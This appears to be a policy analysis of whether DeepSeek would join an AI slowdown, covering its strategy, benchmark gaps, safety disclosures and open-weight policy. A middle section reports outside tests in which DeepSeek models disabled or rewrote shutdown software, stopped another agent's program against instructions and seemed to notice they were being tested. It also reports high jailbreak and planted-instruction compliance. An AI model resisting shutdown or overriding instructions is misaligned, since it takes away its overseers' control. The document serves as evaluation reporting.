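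Suppose DeepSeek is 15 months behind, the middle of the range Liang gave investors, and wants to be six months behind in two years. The table's unit is the progress American labs make in a month at today's rate.

| American labs over the two years | Their progress | Progress DeepSeek needs | DeepSeek's pace, relative to today's American rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their present pace | 24 months | 33 months | 1.4 times |
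| Slow to half that pace | 12 months | 21 months | 0.9 times |
| Stop | None | 9 months | 0.4 times |

If Liang cares mostly about closing the gap with American labs, an American slowdown would let DeepSeek slow down too and still reach its target. But his remarks suggest he cares more about reaching AGI, since he calls it the company's long-term vision and speaks of the gap as a story he would like to rewrite. In that case, DeepSeek would have little reason to slow down because others had, unless it thought AGI was dangerous.

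### Models that help build the next model

Liang told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's models was to be useful to DeepSeek. In The Low Down's translation, he said that a model that helps his researchers lets them build the next version sooner, and he called this the fastest route to AGI. He said AI could not yet do the work without people but was already very useful to them.

He gave the same reason for working on continual learning first. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive at a critical point, he said there would be no such point, but that progress might become non-linear once AI sped up AI research. In the 凤凰网 list he describes a "gradual singularity" after continual learning, when models could do everything people can, including developing better AI.

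Even a lab with no rivals would want good research tools, so this plan does not prove that DeepSeek is racing. But if the plan works, it will make any slowdown harder to verify, because a lab whose models do much of its research could speed up without hiring more people or buying more chips, which are the things outsiders can count.

DeepSeek is also trying to get much more computing, including through the Huawei cluster it reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia.

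### Signs of patience

Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek is in less of a hurry. Liang says his staff rarely work overtime, and he has turned down popular product lines such as video generation. ChinaTalk wrote that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time", and added that a lab that is behind benefits from a long race.

DeepSeek's choice to turn down products is weaker evidence of patience than its short working hours, because a lab racing towards AGI would also turn down products to free people and chips. It is mainly evidence that DeepSeek isn't racing for customers.

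DeepSeek's release dates are mixed evidence on whether it is racing. Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek's new model has been met with a shrug* counted 16 months between V4 and its predecessor, but that count starts from V3 and leaves out R1 and V3.2, which DeepSeek released in between. DeepSeek did not choose all of the delay if the Financial Times was right that failed training runs on Huawei chips had held the company up.

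DeepSeek released models faster in the second half of 2026, with four new versions between late July and 17 October. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Competition is a likely cause, since these releases followed the release of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders. But updating an existing model takes far less work than designing a new one, so the release dates do not show that DeepSeek's research has sped up.

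DeepSeek was not losing customers at the time. It received 24.5% of developers' requests on OpenRouter in the second week of October, more than any other company, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

### How far behind DeepSeek is

Published estimates of the gap vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
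|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V4 report, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | V4 with released American models |
| Estimates cited by Chris McGuire, April 2026 | About 7 months | The United States with China |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | V4-Pro with released American models on nine tests |
| Liang to investors, May 2026 | 12 to 18 months | The United States with China, perhaps including unreleased models |

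McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 gave no sign that the U.S.-China gap was shrinking. He thought the gap might even be widening, because American labs use AI to speed up their own research. Liang has the same strategy, but the labs with the best models should benefit most from it.

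CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the most detailed of these comparisons. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Every 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

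| Test (% solved) | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, unpublished questions) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, unpublished questions) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

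V4-Pro did well on public tests and much worse on the two whose questions CAISI considers uncontaminated. Its training data may have included text resembling the public questions, or those two tests may demand skills in which it is weaker. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* adds that some of DeepSeek's comparisons used older versions of rival models.

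CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to show that its lead in AI is holding. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a private firm, shows a roughly constant one. By both measures, V4-Pro was well behind the best American models in April, and DeepSeek has improved it since.

Liang also said that China had used a twentieth of the computing. If the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a lab with a twentieth of the computing and equally good methods would need roughly 26 months to match today's frontier (4 to the power of 2.16 is about 20). Even the gap Liang gave, 12 to 18 months, is much shorter. DeepSeek may be unusually efficient, Chinese labs may save time by learning from American models, or the true difference in computing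 may be smaller than he said.

### What DeepSeek has said about danger

The published selections support ChinaTalk's observation that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. The 13 questions and answers that The Low Down translated and the 52 remarks that 凤凰网 listed don't mention the risk of losing control of AI or of people using it to cause mass harm. Both are only selections, so the claim that the subject never came up still depends on ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes.

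Liang did not mention safety even when investors asked about recursive improvement and about a critical point on the way to AGI. Both subjects worry safety researchers because people might lose control of AI that improves itself, but he answered by talking about speed and method. He was trying to sell shares and may simply have thought safety was out of place, but he evidently did not think these investors needed reassurance about it.

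DeepSeek's staff have spoken more openly about jobs. Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should help protect society. But someone who fears unemployment may still want to reach AGI quickly and leave governments to deal with the results.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). They promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal security teams. The wording resembles that of the commitments leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul that year.

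For almost two years, DeepSeek did little in public to keep the promise of openness. The main exception was the Nature paper on R1, in which Guo and colleagues rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when DeepSeek's own filters screened its answers. Those tests mostly checked whether R1 would produce harmful content, and gave little evidence about whether it could run a cyberattack or evade human control.

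In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company's documents for V3.2 mentioned no safety testing before release. Hindustan Times found no mention of safeguards in V4's documents the following April. DeepSeek may have run tests without disclosing them. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* cites an unnamed source as saying that the company had tested its models internally for such risks.

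Chinese labs in general publish little about safety. The Bulgarian news site Actualno cites an October 2026 SemiAnalysis count of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only about 31 of them (3.6%) came with published safety test results.

### What outside testers found

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C and all three Chinese companies scored in the D range, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek failed on safety frameworks because it had not published one. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a lab that tests its models but doesn't publish the results scores badly. The panel also praised Chinese rules that require companies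 to label AI content and report incidents.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for misuse in September 2025. R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

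Two Chinese groups published more detailed tests in late 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash-1017 without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The other group, Concordia AI, is a safety organisation that DeepSeek commissioned to produce *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It designed and ran the tests, and said that DeepSeek had agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings.

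Both groups tested whether a model working on a task would interfere with software meant to shut it down.

| Tester and model | Condition | Shutdown software disabled or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Fangcun, V4.1-Flash-1017 | Warning that shutdown was near | 39% of tests |
| Fangcun, V4.1-Flash-1017 | Explicit instruction to allow shutdown | 2% |
| Concordia, V4-Pro-0813 | No added guardrails | 40% |
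| Concordia, V4-Pro-0813 | With guardrails | 12% |

Fangcun's second result suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its job, since a plain instruction almost ended the behaviour. In another test, though, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, which may have made them behave better or worse than in ordinary use.

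Concordia AI also compared V4-Pro-0813 with the April version of V4-Pro, two Chinese rivals and GPT-5.6 Sol on dangerous abilities in five areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It found that V4-Pro was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a full attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests and may make laboratory problems easier for people without the usual expertise.

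The model's defences were much weaker than that ranking suggests. When attackers kept adjusting their prompts to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are extra filters around the model, restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

### A policy for dangerous models

DeepSeek published its first policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia AI's assessment. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek will sort each new model into one of three levels by comparing it with rivals in each area. Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the business magazine, set out the conditions.

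| Level | The model's dangerous abilities | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below those of the best open models | Ordinary checks |
| L2 | At or above the best open models, below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, perhaps with a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models in at least one area | A demonstrated margin of safety |

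If DeepSeek cannot show the margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, replace the model or limit some of its abilities. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that the company will test models with its service filters off before releasing weights, because people who download a model can run it without the filters. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its website and API, so it could sell access to a model without releasing the weights.

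The levels depend on what rivals have already built. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 100 on a test of hacking ability. If the best closed model also scores 100, DeepSeek's model is at L3 and the company must show a safety margin. If the best closed model scores 130 and another open model scores 110, the same DeepSeek model is at L1 and needs only ordinary checks, although it is just as useful to a criminal. DeepSeek's limits on releasing weights would therefore tighten if American labs slowed down and loosen if they sped up. The reports of the policy mention no limit on how fast DeepSeek trains new models.

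Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4-Pro-0813 would have been at L1, so the policy would probably not have stopped its release. If V4.1-Pro is much stronger, it could be the first model to test the policy. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

Other companies had already moved in this direction. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. In October China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and suggested that "world-leading" language models might face limits abroad. The same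 month, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

DeepSeek had several reasons to write a policy, including fear of misuse and a wish to stay ahead of regulation. If it withholds V4.1-Pro's weights, profit may be another. Published test results would help outsiders judge which reason mattered most.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

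Dario Amodei made the best-known proposal for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. The Chinese news site 观察者网 summarises the proposal's three steps in *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). Companies would first accept outside safety evaluations. Leading labs in democracies would then coordinate and agree on common standards, and finally governments with different political systems would try to do the same. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump opposed slowing down.

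Amodei said that any slowdown should, at least in the near term, preserve the lead of America and its allies, and that any deal with China would need strict verification. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

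DeepSeek had little to gain from those terms. In the earlier example of two labs, the lab that saw no danger gained nothing even from an equal slowdown, and these terms would have kept DeepSeek behind with fewer chips. The same example supports Amodei's call for verification. His first step would require the least of DeepSeek, which has since paid for an outside evaluation of its own, though there is no sign that his essay prompted this.

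No news report of the debate seems to quote Liang or DeepSeek as a company on whether to slow down. The closest thing to a reply is a personal WeChat post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who reportedly worked on the V4.1 models. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) reported that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He compared Anthropic's control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wrote that he had stayed at DeepSeek partly because it aimed to build powerful AI and publish it.

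Liu's post is one employee's opinion, but it closely matches the Oxford model's idea of enmity, in which a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster. Amodei fears powerful AI under the Chinese government's control for similar reasons. Two people who feel this way could each want the other side to slow down first.

American labs have not yet slowed down as a group, so DeepSeek's response to a real slowdown is unknown. The Chinese government may decide how it responds. Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in late September, and DeepSeek would have to comply with any limits Beijing accepted. Beijing has given mixed signals about openness. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling in July for China to "encourage open source and openness", but three months later his commerce ministry proposed the export ban.

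### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests, ban customers, fix faults or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies of weights it has published. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that proved able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

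A 2025 update to China's national AI safety framework, quoted by tech360.tv, also warns that open-sourcing foundation models would "widen their impact and complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models.

DeepSeek's open releases limit what any agreement to slow down could achieve. If every lab stopped training, anyone could still use and improve the models DeepSeek has already released. Turning V3 into R1 took little computing, so a small group with a strong open model could add new abilities during a pause. The pause would also have to cover that work, which is much harder to spot than a large training run.

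Open releases also weaken other labs' reasons for restraint. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, warned that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, a company may see little harm in releasing another. A lab that keeps its model private out of caution loses most of the benefit when a rival publishes an equally dangerous one.

Openness makes an agreement easier to enforce in one respect. Publishing a model, unlike training one, cannot be done in secret, so other parties could easily monitor a promise not to release weights above some level of danger. They would still discover a breach only after the files had spread, and no penalty could bring them back, so the checks have to come before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes such a system, in which developers would open each model only as far as its demonstrated safety and likely risks allow.

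DeepSeek's December policy puts the checks at that point, but DeepSeek judges its own safety margin. An agreement between rivals would need outside evaluators with early access and the power to stop a release. Concordia AI had neither when it assessed V4-Pro-0813, and it published its findings 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model.
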